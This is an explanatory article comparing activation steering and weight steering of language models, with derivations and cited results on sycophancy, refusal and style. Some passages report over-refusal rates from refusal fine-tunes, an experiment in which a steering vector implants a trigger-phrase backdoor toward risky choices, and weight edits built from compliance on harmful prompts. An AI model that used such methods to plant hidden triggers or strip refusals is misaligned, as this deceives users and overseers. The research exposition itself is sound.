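# Steering language models through weight edits versus activation additions

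## How do you steer a model through its weights or its activations?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Steering pushes the model towards or away from a general trait by adding a direction to the numbers inside it. The trait might be malice, readiness to refuse requests, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers can also change behaviour by writing instructions into the prompt or training the model on examples. In steering, they first compute a single direction that represents the trait, and can then add a large, small or negative amount of it.

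A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes as it answers a particular prompt. *Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model generates text. *Weight steering* fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then adds the difference between their weights to the model's weights. Both methods can start from the same small set of example answers.

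### Inside the model

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in many early steering experiments, this vector holds 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a prediction of the next token. Because each layer already works by adding to the residual stream, an experimenter can usually add another vector halfway through the stack without disrupting the later layers, at least if the vector isn't too large.

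Much of the work inside a layer is matrix multiplication. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write one such step as

$$h_{i+1} = W h_i + b$$

where $h_i$ is the activation coming in, $h_{i+1}$ is the activation going out, and the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are weights. Activation steering puts an extra term on the end of the right-hand side. Weight steering mostly changes $W$. (The extra term looks a lot like a change to $b$, and Xu and colleagues build a common framework for the two routes on that observation.)

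Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller and more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which both practitioners and researchers rely on for weight steering, trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is a tall thin matrix and $A$ is a short wide one. The number of columns in $B$, called the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, LoRA at rank 32 trains 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6% as many. After training, you can add $BA$ to $W$ and discard $B$ and $A$, which leaves an ordinary model of the original shape.

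### How the two routes developed

The weight route has its roots in work by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They took a model's weights after fine-tuning, subtracted its weights before, and called the result a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of the model's weights. You can scale a task vector $\tau$ by a factor $\lambda$ and add it to any model with the same architecture, which gives $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$. Adding it to the original model with $\lambda = 1$ just gives back the fine-tuned model, so the interesting cases are the others, especially those where $\lambda$ is negative.

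Their toxicity experiment shows why. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on internet comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell to 0.8%, while perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary prose) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning directly on *non-toxic* comments worked less well, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. A random vector of the same size changed nothing. GPT-2 Large is a small, old model and toxicity is an easy trait to spot, so this one result may not generalise, but later work built on it.

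Researchers soon used task vectors for personality as well as skills. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on dialogues that express one of the Big Five personality traits, subtracting the original weights, and adding the scaled difference to other models. The method uses only one fine-tune per trait, without a second for the opposite trait.

Steering language models through their activations took shape in 2023 with a method that needs no training. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones. When they added the difference to the activations for "I hate you because", the model produced a declaration of love instead of an insult. With a wedding vector added at the best layer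 of GPT-2-XL, over 90% of completions used wedding words, compared with roughly 2% without it. People working on image generators had been adding "smile" directions to faces since at least 2016, and Turner and colleagues showed that the same idea worked on text with little effort.

They also sorted earlier work into a small grid by whether the vector is added to weights or activations and by how it is obtained. Task vectors were in the cell for weights and differences after fine-tuning. Their own method was in the cell for activations and differences between prompt pairs. The cell for weights and prompt pairs was empty. The 2025 form of weight steering comes fairly close to filling it, because it uses pairs of opposing prompts to make its training data.

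A single pair of prompts is a noisy thing to build on, though. The words "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and whatever else distinguishes them goes into the vector too. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter on the end, one letter for the behaviour and one for its opposite. They named the method contrastive activation addition, or CAA. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al., 2024, after the surname its first author used in the conference version.)

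Both methods took their current form in 2025. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. They built these vectors from whole responses that a model gives under opposing instructions. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger introduced contrastive weight steering, which uses two opposed fine-tunes instead of the single one behind a task vector.

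### One dataset for both recipes

To steer sycophancy, for example, you need pairs of answers to the same question, one sycophantic and one honest. The easiest way to get them is to have the model write both.

You start with simple questions that reveal something the user believes, such as "I'm pretty sure penguins live at the North Pole, right?" You then write two system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before the conversation. In one, you tell the model to agree with the user and compliment them. In the other, you tell it to correct mistakes plainly. Running every question under both prompts gives you two sets of answers from the same model, and the main difference between them should be sycophancy.

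It is better to word each instruction in several ways, because the quirks of a single wording would end up in the data. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five variants of each instruction and twenty questions per trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses Claude Haiku 3.5 to write five opposing pairs of system prompts, and collects 400 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Sun and Zhang's *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) studies altruism by pairing fifty moral dilemmas with five altruistic and five selfish prefixes, which gives 500 combinations.

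Models don't always follow the prompt, so these pipelines filter their answers. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Neural Transparency* keeps answers written under the positive prompt if they score above 50, and answers written under the negative prompt if they score below 50. Sun and Zhang keep a pair of answers only if both meet their criteria. This discards more data, but it helps keep the subject matter of the two sets matched. If you filter answers individually, the sets can end up covering different subjects. For example, if the model refuses to flatter anyone about medicine, the difference between the sets will partly reflect the difference between medicine and other subjects.

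*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) skips this work by taking 100 items from an existing sycophancy test, each of which already has one completion that endorses the user's false belief and one that corrects it. The activations then come from text the model didn't write, and they may differ slightly from those it produces when generating its own sycophantic answers. There is a similar reason to use the model's own answers when editing weights, since fine-tuning on another writer's text teaches the model that writer's style along with the trait.

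### The activation recipe

Feed each question and answer back through the model and record the residual stream at every layer. For each answer, average the recorded vectors over the answer's tokens, so that a long answer and a short one each give one vector per layer. Write $h_\ell(x)$ for that average at layer $\ell$ on example $x$. The steering vector is the mean over the sycophantic pile minus the mean over the honest pile:

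$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this formula to 53 traits in open-weight models (models whose developers have published the weights).

Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and that they average (3, 5) for sycophantic answers and (1, 5) for honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the sycophantic one gives (2, 0). The second number might encode that all these texts are English answers to short factual questions. Whatever it encodes, it cancels because its average is the same in both sets. Panickssery and colleagues give this cancellation as their reason for changing only the answer letter between paired prompts. In a real model, the vector has thousands of entries and the cancellation is only approximate.

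The next step is to choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector once with a multiplier of 1 and once with −1, and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The best results came at and around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they plotted the activations, answers with and without the behaviour began to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the layers. This is consistent with the steering results, since earlier layers may have no representation of the trait for the vector to change. Other groups search less extensively. *Persona Matters* uses one layer at about half the model's depth for every trait, and Sun and Zhang settle on layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B.

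To steer, add the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer while the model writes:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value makes the model more sycophantic, a negative value makes it less so, and zero leaves it unchanged. In one example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert for every meal. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 7B generates a reply that calls this a great idea. At strength −2, the reply acknowledges the user's enthusiasm and then explains that desserts are high in sugar and fat.

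Papers differ in where they add the steering vector and whether they rescale it first. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. The CAA baseline in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) rescales the vector to length one and adds it at all positions, including the prompt. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* also rescales the vector to length one, but adds it at three neighbouring layers, at the last prompt token and then at each new token. These are all recognisably the same method, but a strength of 2 in one paper has no fixed relation to a strength of 2 in another.

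A vector built this way from responses generated under opposing personality instructions is called a persona vector. The pipeline is attractive because it needs little human work. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a list of 240 traits, including *speculative*, *dramatic* and *acerbic*, and uses a frontier model to write five pairs of opposing system prompts for each. It generates 2,400 responses per trait under the encouraging prompts and another 2,400 under the discouraging ones. It drops traits for which too few prompt pairs produced a gap of at least 50 points in the judge's score, then subtracts the means as above for the rest.

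Sun and Zhang used economic games to test whether the vector changes what a model does or just how it talks. In the Dictator Game, a player gets $100 and decides how much to give a stranger who has no say. Qwen 2.5-7B gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at strength 3. Subtracting the vector had weaker and less consistent effects, and below −2 the offers rose again instead of falling. They offer a plausible explanation based on their measurements. With no instructions, the model's activations and ratings looked much like those under the selfish prefixes, so the unsteered model may already be near the selfish end of the scale, with little room to move further that way. Or perhaps selfishness isn't simply the opposite of altruism, and the straight line from one mean to the other isn't the right axis for both.

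### The weight recipe

You take the same two sets of answers and delete the system prompts, so that each example contains only a question and an answer. If you left in the instruction to flatter the user, the fine-tuned model would mostly learn to flatter when told to, which it could already do. Without the instruction, the model can only raise the probability of the flattering answers by becoming more inclined to flatter by default.

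Call the original weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tune one copy on the sycophantic answers to get $\theta^+$, and another copy, from the same starting point, on the honest answers to get $\theta^-$. With LoRA, this gives a pair of small corrections for each matrix. Then subtract one model from the other, weight by weight:

$$w = \theta^+ - \theta^-$$

and add the result to the original model at the strength you want:

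$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha w$$

For a single matrix, the change is $B^+A^+ - B^-A^-$, which has rank at most $2r$ if each fine-tune has rank $r$. The steered model is a normal set of weights, and anybody can run it without knowing it was steered. As before, a negative $\alpha$ steers towards honesty.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, independently reimplemented Fierro and Roger's method as a baseline for their own method, using refusal as the trait instead of sycophancy. They paired about 700 harmful prompts per category with stock refusals to train $\theta^+$, and with stock phrases of compliance to train $\theta^-$. They applied LoRA to all the linear layers, including attention, and trained for four epochs (passes through the data) with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. They excluded the prompt from the training loss so that the model would learn how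 to respond, not how harmful prompts are worded. Masking the prompt in this way would also help in a sycophancy run, because otherwise the model could learn to state the users' mistaken beliefs.

Some variants train less of the model. Kasliwal and colleagues introduced one in which they find the small part of the network that produces refusals and let the two fine-tunes change only that part, which is under 5% of the parameters. The subtraction and addition are the same as above.

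### What subtracting the opposite fine-tune is meant to cancel

It may not be obvious why the recipe needs $\theta^-$. Ilharco and colleagues' method would have you fine-tune on the sycophantic answers, subtract the original weights, and call it done. The two are closely related, as a line of algebra makes clear. Writing $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ for the task vectors of the two fine-tunes,

$$w = \theta^+ - \theta^- = (\theta^+ - \theta_0) - (\theta^- - \theta_0) = \tau^+ - \tau^-$$

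The weight-steering direction is the difference between two task vectors, $w = \tau^+ - \tau^-$. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers teaches a model to flatter, but it also teaches incidental features of the answers, such as that they are about eighty words long, respond to simple factual questions and never contain bullet points. The honest answers share nearly all of these incidental features. Suppose each task vector is a shared part $c$ plus or minus a trait part $s$, so that $\tau^+ = c + s$ and $\tau^- = c - s$. Using $\tau^+$ alone would include $c$, but the subtraction cancels it and leaves $w = 2s$.

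This method subtracts weights in the same way that the activation method subtracts mean activations, and neither subtraction removes other traits that reliably accompany sycophancy in the data. If the flattering answers are also longer and have more exclamation marks, then $v$ and $w$ will both partly encode length and exclamation marks.

The two task vectors also won't be mirror images in practice. Sun and Zhang's observation about default behaviour suggests that if a model is already fairly honest, training it on honest answers may teach it little about honesty. In that case, $\tau^-$ would be mostly $c$, and $w$ would be close to $s$ instead of $2s$. The second fine-tune would still be useful because it would let us remove $c$.

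The algebra assumes that the effects of weight changes add linearly, and there's reason to doubt that they do. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that task vectors lie in a highly nonlinear space, where combining them can produce behaviour that no simple linear model would predict. LoRA also starts from random numbers, so two separate runs can learn the same shared behaviour through somewhat different changes to the weights. Subtracting one set of changes from the other would then leave some of $c$ behind.

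Kasliwal and colleagues did not set out to measure how much the subtraction helps, but one of their comparisons bears on it. Alongside contrastive weight steering, they tested ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, with nothing subtracted. Across six models and five categories of harm, the fine-tuned models refused at least 93% of harmful prompts, but they also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones, a fault known as over-refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to optimising in the positive direction alone, with neither an opposing signal nor a restriction on which weights could change.

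The paper's own tables don't quite support that reading. The refusal-only model always runs at full strength, while the contrastive vector's strength can be adjusted, and the paper mostly reports results for the vector at lower strengths. For one model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, it also reports results at several strengths. The table below compares the refusal-only model with the contrastive vector at the lowest tested strength that makes Gemma refuse at least 98.5% of harmful prompts, so that the two are about equally aggressive.

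| Category | Refusal-only fine-tune: harmless / harmful prompts refused (%) | Contrastive weight steering: harmless / harmful prompts refused (%) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 57.0 / 99.8 | 42.0 / 99.2 | 2.0 |
| Hate | 18.6 / 99.6 | 23.8 / 98.6 | 2.5 |
| Health | 83.4 / 99.4 | 89.2 / 99.0 | 2.0 |
| Legal | 90.8 / 99.2 | 95.6 / 99.4 | 2.5 |
| Sexual | 68.6 / 99.6 | 32.2 / 99.0 | 1.5 |

The contrastive vector does better in two categories and a bit worse in three. Its good result for sexual content is fragile, because at strength 2.0 it refuses 82% of harmless prompts. On this evidence, the opposite fine-tune makes no consistent difference to selectivity. The proper test would scale the refusal-only task vector down, say to half strength, and compare it with the contrastive vector at equal rates of harmful refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues didn't run that test, and they used a single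 random seed throughout. Refusal templates are also an unusual case, since stock refusals and stock compliance have little in common for the subtraction to remove. Two sets of full-length answers to the same questions share more content, so the case for subtraction is stronger there.

### What each recipe needs

Both methods can use the same dataset, but fine-tuning needs more examples. Turner and colleagues get a usable vector from two prompts, and later work commonly averages over a hundred or so pairs. Fine-tuning on two prompts would not work. Kasliwal and colleagues use 700 examples per category for each side, which is small for fine-tuning, and about 4,000 for one of their variants.

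The activation recipe involves no training in the usual sense. The model only has to read the examples. Nobody computes gradients, the derivatives used to work out how to change each weight, which take up much of the memory in a training run. Panickssery and colleagues could make a steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat in under five minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took them ten minutes on two GPUs, and weight steering needs two such runs per trait. Both methods are practical for models of this size, and LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning.

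Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only exchange text with a company's servers can use neither. Activation steering needs this access every time the model generates text, because the vector has to be added during the computation. That requires software that allows the intervention, and it adds some overhead. Weight steering requires the ability to train the model and edit its weights once. A service that lets customers fine-tune a model but doesn't give them the resulting weights would not be enough, because they would have no weights to subtract.

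Someone steering activations must choose a layer, the token positions and a strength, and may also have to decide whether to rescale the vector first. The strength is the hardest to guess. Kasliwal and colleagues, who used activation steering as one of their baselines, needed a strength of 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,800 for two Gemma models, presumably because activations in the Gemma models are so much larger. Their strengths for contrastive weight steering all fell between 0.6 and 2. With that method, a strength of 1 applies the full difference that training produced, which makes it a natural starting point.

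Weight steering also requires choosing the usual settings of a training run: the learning rate, the number of epochs, the LoRA rank, and which matrices to adapt. Changing any of them means training both copies again. The strength is easy to adjust in either method, because you compute the direction once and only rescale it afterwards, but it needs some care. With LoRA on every linear layer, Gemma-3-4B-IT steered with the health-category vector refused 4.2% of harmless prompts at strength 1.0 and 40.2% at 1.5, a jump that Kasliwal and colleagues call a cliff. At 2.0 it refused 89.2%, so a user who tested only whole-number strengths would go straight from few refusals to refusals of most harmless prompts.

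## Are the two routes mathematically the same?

You can write weight steering and activation steering as changes to different parts of the same formula. A steering vector adds the same amount for every input, while the amount a weight edit adds depends on the input. In practice this difference is sometimes large and sometimes negligible, depending on how much the inputs vary in the ways the edit responds to.

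Recall that a single step inside a layer computes $Wh + b$. The constant vector $b$ is the bias. Xu and colleagues let $W$ and $b$ change at once, each with its own strength:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Subtract the original output, and what remains is the change that steering makes:

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$$

In activation steering, $\Delta W$ is zero and $\Delta b$ is the steering vector, so $\Delta h$ is the same for every $h$. LoRA doesn't change $b$, so its $\Delta h$ is $m_1 BAh$, which depends on $h$. The same is true of contrastive weight steering with LoRA. Fine-tuning that isn't restricted to LoRA can change both $W$ and $b$.

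The forms also differ greatly in size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as a rank-32 LoRA. Xu and colleagues found that steering vectors, LoRA and edits to whole matrices all give similarly shaped curves as the strength rises. However, interventions with similar curves can still act differently on individual inputs.

### An example with two numbers

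Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first is 1 if the user has just stated a belief, and the second measures how much the model is about to flatter them. Let $W$ be the identity matrix and $b$ be zero, so that without steering the output equals the input. Now compare the steering vector $v = (0, 0.5)$ with the weight edit

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

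which takes half of the first entry and adds it to the second.

| Input | Output with the vector | Output with the weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0.5) | (2, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) |

The vector raises flattery for every input, whereas the edit raises it only when the user has stated a belief. Testing only the input (1, 0) would not reveal this difference, because both have the same effect there. The edit does nothing to (0, 1), and for (−1, 0) it lowers flattery.

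This edit has rank one, so you can write it as $\Delta W = u a^\top$, with $u = (0, 0.5)$ and $a = (1, 0)$. For any input $h$, it adds $(a \cdot h)\,u$ to the output, which is the vector $u$ scaled by $a \cdot h$. An edit of higher rank is a sum of several rank-one edits.

It follows that a rank-one edit acts exactly like a constant vector if $a \cdot h$ is the same for every input. Here, that would happen if the first entry were always 1. (Programmers use the same fact as a trick: attach an extra 1 to every input, and a matrix can do the job of a bias.)

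### When a weight edit acts like a fixed vector

Real inputs vary, though not in every possible way. Write $\bar h$ for the average input. Then

$$\Delta W\,h = \Delta W\,\bar h + \Delta W\,(h - \bar h)$$

The constant part $\Delta W\,\bar h$ is the fixed vector closest to the edit in squared error. No fixed vector can reproduce the remaining part, $\Delta W\,(h - \bar h)$, which varies with the input. This part is small if the edit responds little to differences between inputs.

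That is exact for one matrix, but a whole layer also contains nonlinear steps. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, extend the idea to whole layers. They treat the layer's output as a function of the steering strength $s$ and keep the straight-line part of that function near $s = 0$. For a single behaviour and an input $x$,

$$h_{\text{steered}}(x) \approx h(x) + s\,g(x)$$

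where $g(x)$ is the rate at which the output changes as you begin to turn up the weight edit. Since $g(x)$ still depends on the input, they average it over a set of sample inputs, and the average is the steering vector.

This approximation has two sources of error. One is curvature, because the true effect of the edit may not grow in a straight line. Their bound on this error grows with the square of the strength. The other is variation between inputs. They show that the average squared distance between $g(x)$ and the fixed vector is at most

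$$\frac{L^2 Q^2}{2}$$

where $L$ is the largest distance between two sample inputs and $Q$ is a limit on how fast $g$ changes as the input changes. In the two-number example, take (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the sample inputs. Then $L^2 = 2$ and $Q = 0.5$, so the bound is 0.25. The best fixed vector is (0, 0.25), and its average squared error is 0.0625. The bound holds but it's loose, so it is more useful for seeing where the error comes from than for predicting its size.

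Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, also arrive at an average, but they start from prompts instead of fine-tunes. They run a model with and without an instruction and record how the activations differ on each example. The single vector that best fits those differences is their mean, which gives some justification for the averaging step in the activation recipe. The same recordings can also be used to fit a matrix, through a regression that pairs each difference with the activation it came from. Averaging discards the information about which difference came from which input.

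Kunda and colleagues tested how much a model loses when you replace a fine-tune with its average effect. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on three models of up to 7 billion parameters, for three styles of answer: laboured analogies, bullet points, and archaic, showy language. They then compared the full weight edits with the fixed vectors derived from them, using a classifier to check each answer for the style. The average scores include tests in which they steered several styles at once.

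| Style | Fixed vector, one layer (%) | Full weight edit, all layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 20.2 | 74.2 |
| Bullet points | 63.5 | 94.3 |
| Archaic language | 44.2 | 66.1 |
| Average | 42.6 | 78.2 |

The comparison is uneven because the vector acts at one layer and the weight edit acts at all of them. Still, the gap is much wider for analogies than for the other two styles. One possible reason, untested here, is that a bulleted list looks much the same whatever the question, while an analogy has to suit its subject, so the change it needs may vary more from one input to the next.

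The derived vectors beat CAA, which averaged 27.4% at the same layer, though the lead was widest on the Qwen model. Kunda and colleagues also trained a correction to the weight edits to shrink the error terms. It raised the vectors' average from 42.6% to 46.4%, with a gain of 9.3 points on Qwen but only 1.8 on Mistral and 0.2 on Gemma. The theory seems to identify something real, but reducing the error terms helped very little on two of the three models.

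### Fine-tunes that in effect add a constant vector

A fine-tune is sometimes quite close to a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn a general fact from scattered hints. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to pick the risky option in a series of choices, without labeling the risky option, then checked whether the model described itself as a risk-taker. In another, they gave it distances and directions from "City 12345" to known cities and checked whether it could name the city. A third used the inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function.

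For their most detailed analysis, they trained a rank-64 LoRA on a single matrix at the layer that worked best for the task. The matrix was the last one in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They recorded the vectors that the LoRA added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. They then measured the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Its absolute value was almost always close to 1, so the LoRA effectively used a single direction, although its rank allowed up to 64.

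However, because the test ignores the sign, the edit in the two-number example would also pass it perfectly. Everything that edit adds lies along one line, but the amount varies with the input and is sometimes negative. The test therefore shows that the LoRA adds along a single direction, but not that it adds a constant. Wang and colleagues allow for this and describe the addition as possibly conditional.

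They also ran a better test, replacing the LoRA with a fixed vector. They added to the original model a vector with the average direction and average length of the LoRA's additions. On the function task, these extracted vectors worked at early layers, but less well and less consistently than the LoRA did. That is roughly what you'd expect if the LoRA's effect were mostly constant but depended somewhat on the input.

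The experimenters had more success when they trained a steering vector from scratch. On the risk, city and function tasks, the trained vectors matched or outperformed the LoRAs. But the experimenters added each vector only at selected tokens, which were the last token before the answer in the risk task and the code name in the other two. They therefore partly chose when the vector would act, which a weight edit has to learn in training.

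Retraining with a different random seed also gave vectors with fairly low cosine similarity to one another. Several different directions can evidently have the same effect, so a difference in direction alone doesn't show that a weight edit and a steering vector behave differently.

In a fourth task Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose risky options when a trigger phrase appeared and safe ones otherwise, an arrangement known as a backdoor. It looks like a job for an intervention that depends on the input. Yet a fixed vector, always added at the final token, learned it with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. (Neither the vector nor the LoRA made the model any better at reporting that it had a backdoor.)

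The explanation probably lies in attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Each token has a query vector that determines the earlier tokens it draws on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added vector changes the final token's query so that it draws on the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original model's queries at every layer, the backdoor stopped working. So an addition can be constant at the layer where you make it and still have effects that depend on the prompt, because later layers respond to the sum of the vector and everything else in the residual stream.

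*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics. Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved performance as much as full fine-tuning for nearly every pairing of model and dataset, and LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. This suggests that the models could already do most of the reasoning, and that adding a constant vector was enough to bring it out.

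These results show how much a constant vector trained for the purpose can do, but not that the usual recipe of taking a difference of mean activations will find an equally good one. Wang and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from LoRAs at a single layer. When they trained LoRAs on every layer, the model almost completely failed the city and function tests. The usual weight recipe edits many layers, so its effect may not be as close to adding a constant vector.

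### How far steering can copy a fine-tune

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work in the opposite direction. They take fine-tuning as the target and derive which of its effects steering can reproduce. Their analysis starts with the kind of MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

The matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ expand the activation into longer vectors, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $W_d$ brings the result back to the original length.

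First add a small vector $\Delta h$ to the MLP's input. Ignoring terms of second order and above, the output changes by

$$W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h) \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

Now leave the input alone and change the three matrices slightly, as fine-tuning would. The output changes by

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h) \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big]$$

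The brackets have the same form, except that one has $W_g\,\Delta h$ where the other has $\Delta W_g\,h$, and likewise for $W_u$. Steering the input can therefore imitate changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$, but it has no term that corresponds to $(\Delta W_d)\,m$. Adila and colleagues address this by steering after the MLP, where you can add whatever the fine-tune would have added.

A single $\Delta h$ usually cannot match the brackets exactly, term by term, because it would have to satisfy both $W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$, and $W_g$ and $W_u$ have more rows than columns. More importantly for steering vectors, the right $\Delta h$ changes with $h$, so a fixed vector can match the fine-tune only on average.

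Even steering after the MLP can miss part of the layer's output. In the Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole layer's, which also includes the result of attention and the incoming residual stream, carried forward by the skip connection. A correction that depends only on the MLP's output can't easily track changes in the other two. Adila and colleagues therefore intervene at the end of the layer, after everything has been added together. CAA and persona vectors also act on the residual stream, so by this analysis they intervene at a suitable point, but usually at only one layer. Adila and colleagues intervene at every layer, and they acknowledge that their results don't separate the benefit of the location from the benefit of covering all the layers.

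They also show that each route can express functions that the other can't. In their example, the input is a single number $x$, and the MLP computes one feature, $F(x) = \max(x, 0)$. The layer outputs the vector $(x + F(x),\, 0)$. Editing the MLP's output weights can only change how much of $F(x)$ goes into each entry. Their version of steering multiplies the finished sum $x + F(x)$ by chosen numbers. The table shows the results for two inputs and includes the addition of a fixed vector $(c_1, c_2)$ for comparison.

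| Change | Output at $x = -1$ | Output at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Edit to the MLP's output weights | (−1, 0) | ($1 + \alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$) |
| Input-dependent steering | ($-\beta_1$, $-\beta_2$) | ($2\beta_1$, $2\beta_2$) |
| Fixed vector | ($-1 + c_1$, $c_2$) | ($2 + c_1$, $c_2$) |

At $x = -1$ the feature is zero, so the weight edit can't change the output, but both kinds of steering can. Only the weight edit can change the second entry at $x = 1$ while leaving it at zero at $x = -1$, because any change that either kind of steering makes to the second entry at one input also appears at the other. The example holds the feature $F$ fixed, but a real fine-tune can change the weights that compute the features, which gives it more freedom than the table shows.

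What Adila and colleagues call steering is quite different from adding a steering vector, and the difference matters when you read their results. Their main method replaces $h$ with

$$h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are small matrices learned by training on the task. In most of their experiments $\phi$ does nothing, so the change is $W_2 W_1 h$. This has the same form as LoRA's $BAh$. In Xu and colleagues' formula it belongs with $\Delta W$, not with $\Delta b$, even though it acts on activations.

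This method comes within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average across six reasoning and long-context benchmarks, but that result is therefore little evidence about fixed vectors. The experiments also included a version with one trained but fixed vector per layer. The most informative comparison is with the rank-one version, which also adds along one direction at each layer but varies the amount with the input, as the edit in the two-number example does.

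| Model | Fixed vector: average gap to full fine-tuning (points) | Rank-one, input-dependent: average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Letting the added vector depend on the input improved scores in three of the four models, mostly by about a point. A fixed vector recovered most of what fine-tuning achieved, which agrees with the results on trained vectors above. Some tasks showed larger gaps than the averages, however. On ListOps, which tests evaluating long nested lists of operations, full fine-tuning of Qwen 3 4B scored 77.1%, the rank-8 input-dependent version 74.0%, and the fixed vector 65.3%. These tasks also test skill, and a trait such as sycophancy may or may not need less adjustment from one prompt to the next.

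If weight edits and steering can express different functions, training both together might do better than either alone. When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and a steering adapter together, the two learned largely the same change, and the combination gained little. When they forced the two to write in perpendicular directions, the combination got the best score in three of nine pairings of model and benchmark and tied for best in two more. The two forms therefore overlap more in practice than the theory requires, at least when they are trained on the same data.

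All of this mathematics is first-order, so it applies to small changes, and Adila and colleagues warn that it may break down for large ones. They found that nonlinear adapters did no better than linear ones in Qwen models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, which they take as support for the approximation. But that comparison doesn't test high steering strengths, and people often raise the strength until the model's behaviour visibly changes.

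### Can you store a steering vector in the weights?

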